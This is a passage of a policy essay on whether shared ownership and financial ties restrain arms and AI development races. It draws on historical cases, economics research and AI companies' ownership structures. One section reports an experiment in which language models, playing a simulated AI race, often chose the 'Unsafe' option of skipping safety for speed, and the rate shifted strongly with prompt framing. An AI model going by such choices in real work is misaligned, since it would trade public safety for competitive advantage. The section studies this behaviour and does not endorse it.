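The closest precedent for companies that race while sharing owners comes from the arms industry. The Nobel Dynamite Trust, a London holding company founded in 1886, owned shares in explosives makers in Britain and Germany and had shareholders in both countries. *The Nobel-Dynamite Trust Company Ltd. in London*, an entry in a German share directory, lists the trust's holdings shortly before the First World War. The table converts the German holdings at about 20.4 marks to the pound.

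| Company | Registered in | Face value of the trust's shares |
|---|---|---|
| Nobel's Explosives | Glasgow | £800,000 |
| Australian Explosives & Chemical | London | £50,000 |
| Alliance Explosives | London | £10,000 |
| Dynamit AG, formerly Alfred Nobel & Co. | Hamburg | £588,000 |
| Deutsche Sprengstoff | Hamburg | £61,000 |
| Dresdner Dynamitfabrik | Dresden | £36,000 |
| Rheinische Dynamitfabrik | Cologne | £33,000 |

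About 45% of these holdings were German by face value. Market values may have been quite different, but the trust clearly had a large stake in both countries.

According to the directory, the trust's main purpose was to even out profits. Explosives factories sometimes blew up, and a long closure could wipe out much of a company's income for the year. Shareholders who owned a little of every factory no longer had to fear that one accident would ruin them. Owning shares in several AI labs cannot protect investors from a catastrophe that destroys every developer at once, so they would still have reason to fear one.

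In 1889, the dynamite companies also agreed with four German gunpowder makers to pool their profits and divide them in fixed proportions. A company entitled to 20% of the pool would gain nothing by taking 100 marks of profit from another member, because the total would stay the same. The agreement removed the motive to compete as completely as a 50% exchange of shares does in the two-lab model.

But that did not give the owners a reason to slow an arms race. Governments were racing, and the companies supplied them. If Britain ordered more explosives and Germany did the same in response, the trust could profit from both orders. A frontier lab differs because it is itself in the race and can lose. A chip maker that sells to developers in both countries would be a closer parallel to the trust, because its shareholders gain when both sides spend more.

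It is unclear how much the trust earned from military orders. In June 1915, the Labour politician Philip Snowden asked in Parliament why the government had not acted against a company that supplied explosives to Germany. According to Hansard (1915), the official record of debates, the Admiralty's spokesman replied that the products the trust's companies exchanged had been for mining and other commercial uses, and that the British companies did not appear to have made ammunition for Germany. He said the German companies had been free to make explosives for their own government, and Britain could not have stopped them.

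That answer contains no sign that the trust's nine British and five German directors tried to slow either country's preparations. This is weak evidence that they didn't try, since Snowden had asked about helping the enemy and the government wanted to reassure the public. The directors' minutes and letters would be better sources. Still, if the German companies could arm their government while a London company held large stakes in them, the ownership cannot have been much of a restraint.

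The way the trust ended is more encouraging about expropriation risk. Another answer in Hansard (1915) says the Home Office allowed the trust to negotiate the disposal of its German shares during the war. In August, Papers Past's *Nobel's Explosive Coy* (1915) reported that the Glasgow company was taking over the British assets and becoming entirely British. By November 1916, British and German shareholders had exchanged their interests, and a minister called the transfer absolute (Hansard, 1916). Accounts differ on who wanted the break-up. The Admiralty said the trust was dissolving itself, while Museum Wales' *Nobel Industries Ltd* attributes the break-up to the government.

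Investors on both sides therefore recovered something from enemy territory during a world war. The exchange was possible because each side held assets that the other wanted. Because Chinese investors own far less of American AI companies than Americans own of Chinese ones, Americans would have less to trade.

During the naval race, the Harvey United Steel Company collected royalties on its patents for hardening warship steel, so its owners gained when any navy ordered more armored ships. It was formed in 1901 from two companies that owned rights to the hardening method, according to Grace's Guide's *Harvey United Steel Co*. Critics of the arms trade called it an international trust and said that armor makers in several rival countries were among its owners.

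Licensing also spread the technology among rivals, so a navy that bought the new armor could not expect to be its only owner for long. Britain acquired the rights to an improved process from the German company Krupp in 1895, and the United States followed in 1898, according to Maritime History of the Great Lakes.

Campaigners may have exaggerated the company's later importance. Winston Churchill, then head of the Admiralty, told Parliament that the Harvey patents had expired in 1905 and the company's other patents in 1909 (Hansard, 1914). Royalties ended on those dates, and the company apparently closed in 1912. It therefore had little to gain from the last years of the Anglo-German naval race and no obvious way to slow it. Its history and the Nobel trust's suggest that shared ownership can coexist with an arms race. They are weaker evidence about AI labs, whose owners have more to fear from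 the product.

### Japan and the expectation of being cut off

In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that whether a country goes to war depends less on how much it trades now than on how much it expects to trade later. Expecting trade to continue gives a country a reason to keep the peace, but a country that expects to lose trade may fight before it becomes weaker.

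*Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016) reviews the book and repeats one of its examples. A country without trade produces 100. Trade raises this to 110, but the country then specializes, so a sudden cutoff would leave it with 85. Suppose its leaders think war would leave them with 95. The same amount of trade today can then lead to peace or war, depending on how likely they think it is to continue. If they see an 80% chance, peace is worth 105 on average and they keep it. If they see a 20% chance, peace is worth 90 on average and they fight.

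Copeland's longest case study is Japan. The United States supplied about 80% of Japan's imported oil, according to Defense Media Network's *The Noose Around Japan's Neck*. It ended a commercial treaty with Japan in January 1940 and froze Japanese assets in American banks on July 26, 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern French Indochina. The freeze effectively cut off trade and oil, according to the Star-Advertiser, and Japan predicted that its fuel oil would run out in two years. In return for restoring the supply, the United States wanted Japan to leave its alliance with Germany and Italy and withdraw from China and Indochina. Japan refused and attacked Pearl Harbor in December.

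Copeland argues that Japanese leaders had long believed their country's future depended on access to resources abroad, and chose war as that access disappeared. Benjamin Fordham, one of the book's reviewers, thinks the same events fit a simpler story of coercion, in which the less dependent country used its leverage to demand concessions and the demand led to war. Fordham adds that assassinations and other pressures had already removed more moderate Japanese leaders, leaving those who were willing to start a war that many of them expected to lose.

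Historians also disagree about what Washington intended. Some think officials turned a limited freeze into a complete embargo without clear orders from President Franklin Roosevelt. Lehmann (2009) concludes that the embargo was deliberate and grew out of a policy, dating from the years after the First World War, that had helped make Japan dependent on American oil. The defense scholar Jeffrey Record, quoted in the Star-Advertiser, argues that the economic campaign made sense only as a way to weaken Japan before a war that was coming anyway. If Record is right about the war, the embargo may have affected its timing more than its likelihood.

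Copeland's theory also has problems. Patrick Shea, another reviewer, asks why Japan's leaders, if they were looking ahead, did not attack before the oil stopped. Until the negotiations failed, they may have hoped to restore the supply. Shea also notes that a country can adapt to a cutoff, so in the example its output should eventually recover from 85 to 100. Gartzke objects that the theory is less new than it seems, because opportunity costs always concern the future. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, criticize the theory for not explaining where expectations come from.

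Even so, expectations about future access probably matter for AI. American stakes in private Chinese developers are already small and shrinking, so removing what is left might change little. A new investment ban could have a larger effect if Beijing took it as a sign that chips, software and customers would be next. Chinese developers might then hurry to use what they could still buy. But oil was far harder for Japan to replace than an American shareholder is for a Chinese lab, so the Japanese case is much stronger evidence about the risk of cutting off essential supplies than about the risk of selling shares.

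### How little a few wars can prove

Even a well-documented war is weak evidence about how likely war was. Suppose that financial ties halved the yearly chance of a war among Europe's great powers, from 4% to 2%. Over the 43 years from 1871 to 1914, the chance of at least one war would be 58% with the ties and 83% without them. War would be more likely than not in both cases, so the outbreak of war in 1914 is little evidence of whether the ties reduced the risk.

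Choosing cases because they ended in war makes this worse. Copeland studied 40 periods between 1790 and 1991, far more than most historical studies, and reported support for his theory in 86.7% of them. But all were periods of crisis or war, or the years leading up to them. Fordham points out that this excludes rivals who stayed at peace, such as Britain and the United States after their dispute over Venezuela's border in 1895–96. If trade helped keep that peace, Copeland's method would miss it.

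Peaceful cases are harder to study because restraint leaves fewer records. Gartzke and Lupu note that the leaders who worry most about economic losses may avoid crises altogether, and may credit diplomacy when they do back down. Similarly, managers at an AI company whose shareholders also own part of a rival may describe a month's delay in a release as ordinary testing, whether or not those shareholders influenced it.

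## Experiments on shareholding and on race behaviour

Experimenters can assign shares at random and compare the results, whereas no one can observe how past rivals would have behaved with different shareholdings. In an experiment in Israel, voters who received shares became more likely to support parties that favored peace talks, though Palestinian shares had no larger effect than Israeli ones. In other experiments, people and language models played a simulated AI race. Players often chose the unsafe option, but none owned a stake in a rival.

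### Shares for Israeli voters

In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2018) studied 1,345 Jewish Israelis around the election of March 17, 2015. They recruited participants from an internet survey panel and included extra supporters of centrist parties, who often switch sides. They randomly assigned 1,036 participants to receive financial assets and the other 309 to a control group.

| What people received | Number of people | What they could trade |
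|---|---|---|
| Israeli stocks | 414 | The Tel Aviv 25 index, a bank or a telecoms company |
| Palestinian stocks | 416 | The Palestinian market index, a bank or a telecoms company |
| Vouchers to buy stocks | 206 | The Tel Aviv 25 index, except for four people who got indexes from nearby countries |

Each participant started with assets worth about $50 or $100. Every week, they could buy or sell up to a tenth of their holdings, and they lost that tenth if they entered no decision. About a third had to cash out just before the election and the rest two weeks after it.

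Jha and Shayo asked about politics in separate, anonymous surveys so that participants wouldn't just say what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. This seems to have worked, because only one of the 840 people who took up the assets mentioned the election when asked what the study was for.

In the control group, 24.8% voted for left-wing parties, which wanted to restart peace talks, and 35.8% voted for right-wing parties, which were skeptical of them. Among people assigned assets, 30.9% voted left and 31.2% voted right. Most of those who moved shifted only one step, from right to center or from center to left. The evidence for the left's gain is fairly strong, but the right's loss fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

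People with assets also became more willing to accept specific concessions, such as dividing Jerusalem. Their views on economic policy hardly changed. A year later, Jha and Shayo reached 943 of the participants, and those assigned assets were still 4.9 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for the left.

### Learning or self-interest

The results suggest that participants did not vote for the left to make money. Peace talks tend to raise Israeli and Palestinian share prices, so a profit motive should have had the strongest effect on people who still owned assets on election day. Those people moved left by about 0.04, on a scale where a right-wing vote counts as 0 and a left-wing vote as 1, compared with about 0.08 for people who had already cashed out. Doubling the assets from $50 to $100 also made no significant difference.

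Jha and Shayo think the effect came from learning instead. People assigned assets knew more about how the stock market had performed and read more financial news. They also expected a peace agreement to do more for Israel's economy, especially if they had not traded shares recently, but they did not expect it to do more for their own finances. This part of the analysis is exploratory, and the change in economic expectations accounts for only about 16% of the effect on votes.

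If learning is the main cause, financial decoupling might do less harm than the restraint argument predicts, because an American investor who sells shares in a Chinese AI company keeps the knowledge gained from owning them. But a $100 stake is a poor test of self-interest. Jha and Shayo accept that larger holdings could give people a direct incentive, and a venture fund with $50 million in a Chinese developer has much more reason to consider its own losses.

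### Owning the other side's shares

Decoupling replaces a rival's shares with domestic ones, so the closest comparison is between Israeli and Palestinian assets. Jha and Shayo had expected Palestinian shares to have the larger effect. On the same scale from 0 to 1, Palestinian shares moved votes left by 0.03, while the other assets moved them left by 0.07. The difference was not statistically significant, and the effects on attitudes toward peace were almost identical.

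Palestinian shares may have had an advantage that did not show up in the results, because people were less willing to accept them and paid less attention to them afterward, and because Israeli shares happened to perform better during the experiment. But people with Palestinian shares were 40 percentage points more likely to name peaceful relations with neighbors as the main influence on their asset's value, which suggests that they saw the connection more clearly despite paying less attention to their shares.

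The experiment supports the idea that owning shares can make people less hostile, but not that the shares must be the rival's. It could not test expropriation risk, because no government could have seized the assets, which were claims on Jha and Shayo's research funds that tracked real prices. The participants were also voters, who have no direct say in how long a company tests its products.

### The rules of the AI race game

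Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied speed and safety directly in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. Unlike the formal models of AI races, the experiment recorded how people behaved.

In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe without seeing the other's choice. Safe moves a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moves it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earns more in the round itself:

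| Your choice | You earn if your rival chooses Safe | You earn if your rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds, and after each round from the fifth on there is a 20% chance that it ends. Whoever has taken more steps wins a prize of 100, worth £2, and tied players get 50 each. A winner or tied player, but not a loser, may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the fraction of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, if the maximum was 60%, a player who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds would face a 20% risk.

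Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the average under these rules. Two players who always choose Safe earn 59 each. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect about 61 when the maximum risk is 10%, but only 27 when it is 60% and 7 when it is 90%. However, a player whose rival always chooses Safe can win with a single Unsafe move, and can expect about 99 by doing so even at the highest risk level.

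### What people and models chose

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game against copies of themselves and compared them with the human participants. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%.

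The table shows how often players chose Unsafe at each maximum risk. The human figures leave out the first round, and each model figure comes from ten races.

| Players | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
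| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The three Gemini models chose Unsafe less often as the risk rose, while the two GPT models showed no consistent trend. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

People responded only weakly. Fernández Domingos and Han originally planned to compare only the 60% and 90% levels, and found no difference between them. They added the 10% level later. In that group, 69% of people were South African, compared with 23% at the 60% level, so some of the eight-point gap may reflect who took part. After they adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the gap was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

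This slightly weakens the restraint argument. If people hardly react when their own maximum risk of losing everything rises from 60% to 90%, they may not react much to holding a small share in someone else's winnings.

The rival's previous choice mattered more. A person's odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. Anything that prevented the first Unsafe move, including a stake in the rival, could therefore prevent later ones. But this is a correlation that Fernández Domingos and Han found after their planned tests had failed, and earlier events in a race could have influenced both players.

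The evidence on the effect of falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant and depended on which other factors the analysis included. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect of being behind was small and in the opposite direction.

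The language models are poor stand-ins for human managers. People's strategies varied far more than those of any one model, and a model's choices depended heavily on how the researchers described its company's executive. Changing that description from very cautious to very risk-tolerant raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Pham and colleagues also found that an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the game's rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. The newer models may do better, but a model could make a sensible-looking move without having followed the race.

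The game also differs from a real AI race in ways that limit the evidence it provides about unsafe racing. Every participant had one rival and the same prize, so the results cannot show how much less often people would choose Unsafe without competition. In the game, a setback hurts only the company that suffers it, whereas an AI accident could also ruin a rival or harm the public.

### An experiment that would combine the two

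A direct test would give randomly chosen players in the race game a share of each other's earnings. The size of the share matters a great deal. The table covers the earlier nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60% and a rival who always chooses Safe.

| Each player's stake in the other | Expected earnings from always choosing Safe | Expected earnings from one Unsafe move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 103 |
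| 10% | 59 | 94 |
| 25% | 59 | 79 |
| 45% | 59 | 61 |
| 50% | 59 | 56 |

A player who cares only about money would still cheat with a stake of 45%, but would gain very little by it. If small stakes made people much more careful, the cause would probably be something other than money, such as trust. The experimenter could check this by giving some players shares in an unrelated pair's race. If those players also became more careful, the cause would be owning shares in general, as it may have been in Israel.

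The experiment would also need a risk of seizure. In some races, a computer would void the stakes at random. With 45% stakes and an even chance of seizure, one Unsafe move would bring in about 82 instead of 61. In other races, each player could seize the rival's stake at any time and send a message threatening to do so. To imitate decoupling, some of these players would have to sell their stakes to the experimenter for a fixed sum halfway through.

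The arguments about decoupling predict different results:

| Group | Shares restrain their holders | Stakes invite coercion | Leverage restrains a reckless rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% stakes that nobody can seize | Slightly fewer Unsafe moves than with no stakes | No change | No change |
| 45% stakes that nobody can seize | Far fewer | No change | No change |
| 45% stakes that a computer may seize | Somewhat fewer | Little change | No change |
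| 45% stakes that the rival may seize | Fewer, if players expect to keep them | More | Fewer, mostly after threats |
| The same stakes, sold halfway through | Unsafe moves rise after the sale | Unsafe moves fall after the sale | Unsafe moves rise after the sale |

If stakes are too weak to affect behaviour, none of these groups should differ much from players with no stakes. The forced sale would be the most informative, because the restraint and coercion arguments imply opposite results for it.

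This is a demanding test of the coercion argument. If both players always seized each other's stakes, they would earn exactly what they would earn with no stakes, so money alone would give them no extra reason to choose Unsafe. If they still chose Unsafe more often than players in races without stakes, that would suggest that the threat of seizure itself makes people afraid or resentful. The coercion argument is roughly that the threat does the same to governments.

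Such an experiment would be fairly cheap. If people's choices varied as much as in the original game, detecting an eight-point difference between two groups would take at least 140 people in each, and perhaps twice as many because partners influence each other. Paying six groups of 280 people £7 each, the most that Fernández Domingos and Han's participants could earn, would cost less than £12,000.

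A later version of the experiment could separate ownership from control by having one person own the shares while another, on a fixed salary, chooses between Safe and Unsafe. If the shares changed what owners wanted but not what managers did, shareholding alone would probably be a weak restraint on real AI companies too.

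## Competition between companies that share owners

An investor who owns shares in several competing companies can lose money when those companies compete hard. Economists disagree about how much this changes what companies do, even in the airline industry, where the evidence is most detailed. The leading American AI developers already share some large investors, and several of those investors build rival models themselves. There is little sign that shared ownership has slowed any of the developers down, partly because many of the shares carry no voting rights.

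### What a shared owner wants

Suppose an airline cuts its fares on a route and gains $4 million in profit, while the only other airline on the route loses $6 million. An investor who owns 5% of only the first airline makes $200,000, but one who owns 5% of both loses $100,000 overall and would have preferred the old fares.

That preference matters only if it reaches the managers. Economists therefore estimate the weight that managers give to a rival's profits from two facts about each shareholder: how much control the shareholder has, and how much of each company the shareholder owns. For company A and its rival B, adding up over all of A's shareholders:

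weight on B's profits = sum of (control of A × share of B) ÷ sum of (control of A × share of A)

The result depends heavily on who else owns company A. In the table, a fund owns 10% of both companies, control is proportional to shares, and A's other shareholders own nothing in B.

| Who owns the other 90% of A | Weight on B's profits |
|---|---|
| One founder | 0.01 |
| Nine investors with 10% each | 0.10 |
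| 9,000 investors with 0.01% each | 0.99 |

The last figure is hard to believe because it implies that a fund with a tenth of the votes gets almost everything it wants, even though small shareholders can outvote it and managers may earn bonuses for beating competitors. But it is the only one of the three figures above 0.71, the weight at which a company in the example of two AI developers stops skipping its safety tests.

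### Airline fares

*Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2014) is the best-known study of the question. It uses a standard measure of market concentration, the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and two airlines that each have half of a route score 2,500 + 2,500 = 5,000. The study then adjusts the score upward for common ownership. If each of the two airlines puts a weight of 0.4 on the other's profits, the score rises from 5,000 to 7,000.

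American antitrust guidelines at the time presumed that a merger was likely to increase market power if it added more than 200 points in an already concentrated market. Azar and colleagues found that common ownership had added about ten times that much in the US airline industry.

They then followed individual routes from 2001 to 2014 and found that fares tended to rise when common ownership did. They estimated that fares on the average route were 3% to 7% higher ($9 to $21 on a $300 ticket) than they would have been if the airlines had separate owners.

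Something else might have raised both common ownership and fares, so Azar and colleagues also studied the asset manager BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors. Both firms owned airline shares, so the merger increased common ownership, and it did so more on some routes than on others. BlackRock is unlikely to have bought such a large business because of fares on particular routes. Common ownership and fares were still linked when the researchers used only the changes in ownership caused by the merger.

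Critics pointed out that the adjusted score can change even when nobody has traded a share. If one of the two airlines in the example grows to 90% of the route, the points added by common ownership fall from 2,000 to 720. Fares also affect market shares, because passengers leave an expensive airline. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone reanalyzed the data in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022) and concluded that the correlation came from the market shares in the measure, not from ownership or control. They also found that the results depended on how one measures investors' control. Daniel O'Brien, who had helped devise the adjusted score, reanalyzed airline fares with three colleagues in 2017 and found no evidence that common ownership had raised them.

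*A Refutation of 'Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects'*, a reply by the original study's researchers, disputes the placebo that Dennis and colleagues relied on, a version of the measure that was supposed to hold market shares fixed. According to the reply, the placebo did not hold them fixed, because airlines enter and leave routes during the period, and it was strongly correlated with market shares.

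If the reply is right, the critics' test fails, but it is still difficult to separate the effect of ownership from the effect of market shares. The study's most persuasive evidence concerns one merger in one industry. Even if the fare estimates are correct, an effect of 3% to 7% suggests that shared owners weaken competition without coming close to ending it.

### Research that takes customers and research that spills over

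AI companies in a race compete in research more than on price, and theory predicts that shared owners can either slow research or speed it up. Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2024), in *Innovation*, explain that the effect depends on what a discovery does to rivals. If it mostly takes their customers, a common owner wants less research. If rivals can learn from it, a common owner wants more, because a company acting alone does too little research when others get part of the benefit.

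The table shows two cases of a research project that costs a lab 60. In the first, the results take customers from a rival, and in the second, the rival can use the results.

| | Takes the rival's customers | Helps the rival |
|---|---|---|
| What the lab earns, before costs | 80 | 40 |
| Effect on the rival | −60 | +60 |
| Lab's net gain if it ignores the rival | +20 | −20 |
| Lab's net gain with a weight of 0.5 on the rival | −10 | +10 |

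With the shared owner, the lab cancels the project it would otherwise have chosen and goes ahead with the one it would have rejected.

Data on American companies fit this pattern. Antón and colleagues found that the association between common ownership and innovation was more positive among companies with similar technology and less positive among companies with similar products. As in the airline study, the results held when they used only the changes in common ownership that came from BlackRock's purchase of Barclays Global Investors.

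Frontier labs both sell similar products to many of the same customers and use similar methods, so these results do not show whether shared owners would speed them up or slow them down.

Drug startups may be a closer parallel, since they race for patents and depend on venture capital. In a 2023 study, Xuelin Li, Tong Liu and Lucian Taylor found that venture investors who owned shares in competing drug startups tended to hold back projects and withhold money at the startup that was behind. This slows the race by weakening the laggard, which could give the leader more time to be careful. But venture investors often have board seats and decide whether a startup gets its next round of funding. A shareholder without a board seat or control over funding could not have done the same.

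Common ownership is more likely to help with safety research. If one lab publishes a better way to detect deception in its models, its rivals can use the method too, so a common owner has a reason to fund work that no single lab would. A common owner also has more to lose if an accident at one lab leads customers or regulators to turn against all of them.

Reducing competition could also make AI less safe, because companies sometimes compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls this a "race to the top" and says that Anthropic, which he leads, has tried to start one. If customers choose a developer for its safety record, an investor who owns shares in all the developers has less reason to pay for safety improvements that only move customers from one to another.

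### Who owns the American labs

Microsoft, Google and Amazon all develop models that compete with those of the labs they partly own. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have each invested in more than one lab.

| Investor | Investment in OpenAI | Investment in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27% in October 2025 | Part of a $26 billion share purchase in November 2026 |
| Amazon | Up to $50 billion promised in February 2026 | 14.6%, non-voting |
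| Google | None | 13.4%, non-voting |
| Nvidia | $30 billion promised in February 2026 | $10 billion of non-voting shares in November 2026, besides earlier investments |

The percentages for Anthropic come from its final prospectus, as reported in Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). At the offer price, Amazon's shares were worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. Amazon also has notes that it could convert into enough shares to own 23.6%, but it may convert them only while its stake is no more than 12%. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) lists the chip and cloud suppliers, including Nvidia, Microsoft and AMD, that agreed to buy the $26 billion of non-voting shares. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI has probably fallen since 2025, because OpenAI has issued more shares. Nvidia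 also invested in Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI.

These investors are suppliers as well as shareholders. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two main American antitrust agencies, published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the agreements gave the investors a share of the developers' revenue or profits, some rights to be consulted, and access to sensitive technical and business information. The developers also had to spend much of the invested money on their investors' cloud services.

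The ties to Anthropic have since become much larger. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon over the next several years, whether or not it uses the computing power. Cloud companies' marketplaces brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, and the companies keep a fee on those sales.

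A supplier usually wants its customer to grow. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. Such targets could reward Anthropic for releasing models earlier. Nvidia has even less reason to want restraint, since it sells chips to most of the competitors.

### Money without votes

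Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 shows how completely a company can separate financial interest from control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
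| F | A company that the seven founders own (one share) | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on a few matters | No |

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in Anthropic. The founders keep 50.1% of the vote until the number of them still at the company has been below three for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. An investor who bought a tenth of the Class A shares would get just under 5% of the vote, and the founders could still outvote all the other shareholders combined.

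Amazon and Google can't vote their Class N shares in Anthropic, which gain votes only when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. Their control of Anthropic is therefore zero in the formula above, so their holdings give Anthropic's managers no reason to care about Amazon's or Google's profits.

Google's managers, by contrast, can take Anthropic's value into account when they plan Google's own releases, because Google receives 13.4% of Anthropic's value to shareholders. They don't need votes in Anthropic to do this. In the safety-testing example, a 13.4% stake in the rival would lower Google's gain from skipping the tests from 30 to 24.4. A passive stake can therefore restrain the developer that holds it, but not the rival that issued the shares.

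Anthropic's arrangement also prevents shareholders who want faster development from taking control. A pension fund that thought Anthropic was testing its models for too long could sell its shares or complain, but it could not replace the board. The people in control may not use that freedom to be careful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and that the trust looks better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to AI safety.

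### Have these ties slowed the race?

Google and Amazon kept building competing models after they invested in Anthropic. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Vanderpool, a newsletter writer. Two months later, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer and called for developers to slow down. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research.

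Defenders of the restraint argument could reply that the race would have been even faster without these stakes, and nobody can rule that out by observing the same labs with different owners. But by Lichtenberg's figures, the stakes also gave Anthropic about $51 billion from Amazon and Google, which it could spend on computing power and researchers. Without that money, there might have been one fewer company at the frontier, unless other investors had stepped in. An additional strong rival gives a developer more reason to hurry, and a 13.4% interest in that rival is unlikely to offset this.

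One possible test would compare how Google responds to releases from Anthropic, in which it owns a stake, with how it responds to releases from OpenAI, in which it owns none. If the stake matters, Google should hurry less after an Anthropic release than after an equally impressive OpenAI release. The difference would be hard to detect, because Google sells the same models against both companies and cannot delay a release against only one of them.

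Investors could also demand more safety work as a condition of further funding. That demand now seems unlikely to put much pressure on Anthropic, which by Mowshowitz's calculation had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion. Its need for computing power gives its partners more influence over it, and its prospectus warns that cloud providers may put their own needs or those of other customers first. But Amazon and Google would have that influence as suppliers even if they sold all their shares in Anthropic.

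### Passive stakes in China

American investors' remaining holdings in China's listed AI developers are much smaller than Google's stake in Anthropic. The holders are mostly funds and individuals that don't release AI models themselves, so they would have to get an American developer to delay a release, and they may have little power to do that.

Imagine an American developer whose founders have 51% of the votes but only 12% of the shares. An index fund owns 7% of the developer, with 7% of the votes, and 3% of a Chinese rival. If all the other shareholders are tiny and own nothing in the rival, the weight on the rival's profits is:

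(0.07 × 0.03) ÷ (0.51 × 0.12 + 0.07 × 0.07) ≈ 0.03

With a weight of 0.03, the developer in the safety-testing example gains 28.7 by skipping its tests, instead of 30. Forcing the fund to sell its Chinese shares on an exchange would remove that small effect without taking any money from the Chinese developer.

A stake with real influence, such as one that gives a venture fund board seats at developers in both countries, could do more to reduce competition between them, but it would also be more likely to break antitrust law.

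### When restraint is collusion

The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade. An investor can help form such an agreement by relaying promises between companies, even if their managers never speak to each other. The Clayton Act bans share purchases that may substantially reduce competition, but exempts shares that an investor buys solely as an investment and does not use to reduce competition.

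A dispute over coal is the closest precedent for shared owners restraining an industry in the public interest. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. The states alleged that the three had used their shares in competing coal producers to press for lower output, partly in the name of climate goals, and that this had raised energy prices. The asset managers denied it. In August 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the case to continue.

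AI developers now face a similar claim, though it does not depend on shared ownership. On September 18, 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of their products. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some conversations about safety. Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company did not intend to wait for one. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the response as an acceptance.

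The complaint does not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and sincere concerns may not be a defense. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. An antitrust expert cites that case in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which asked a group of specialists whether developers should have an antitrust exemption for agreements to slow down. Most opposed one but wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies, such as letters telling companies in advance whether a plan was acceptable. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that keep out competitors.

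US officials are suspicious of the companies' motives. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of developers that ask for safety rules and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360 also reported that the Trump administration later called the request "moat-digging," meaning an attempt to protect the leading companies from new competitors. Critics of the industry's power largely agree. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. An agreement that slows every company by the same amount keeps the leader ahead, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it.

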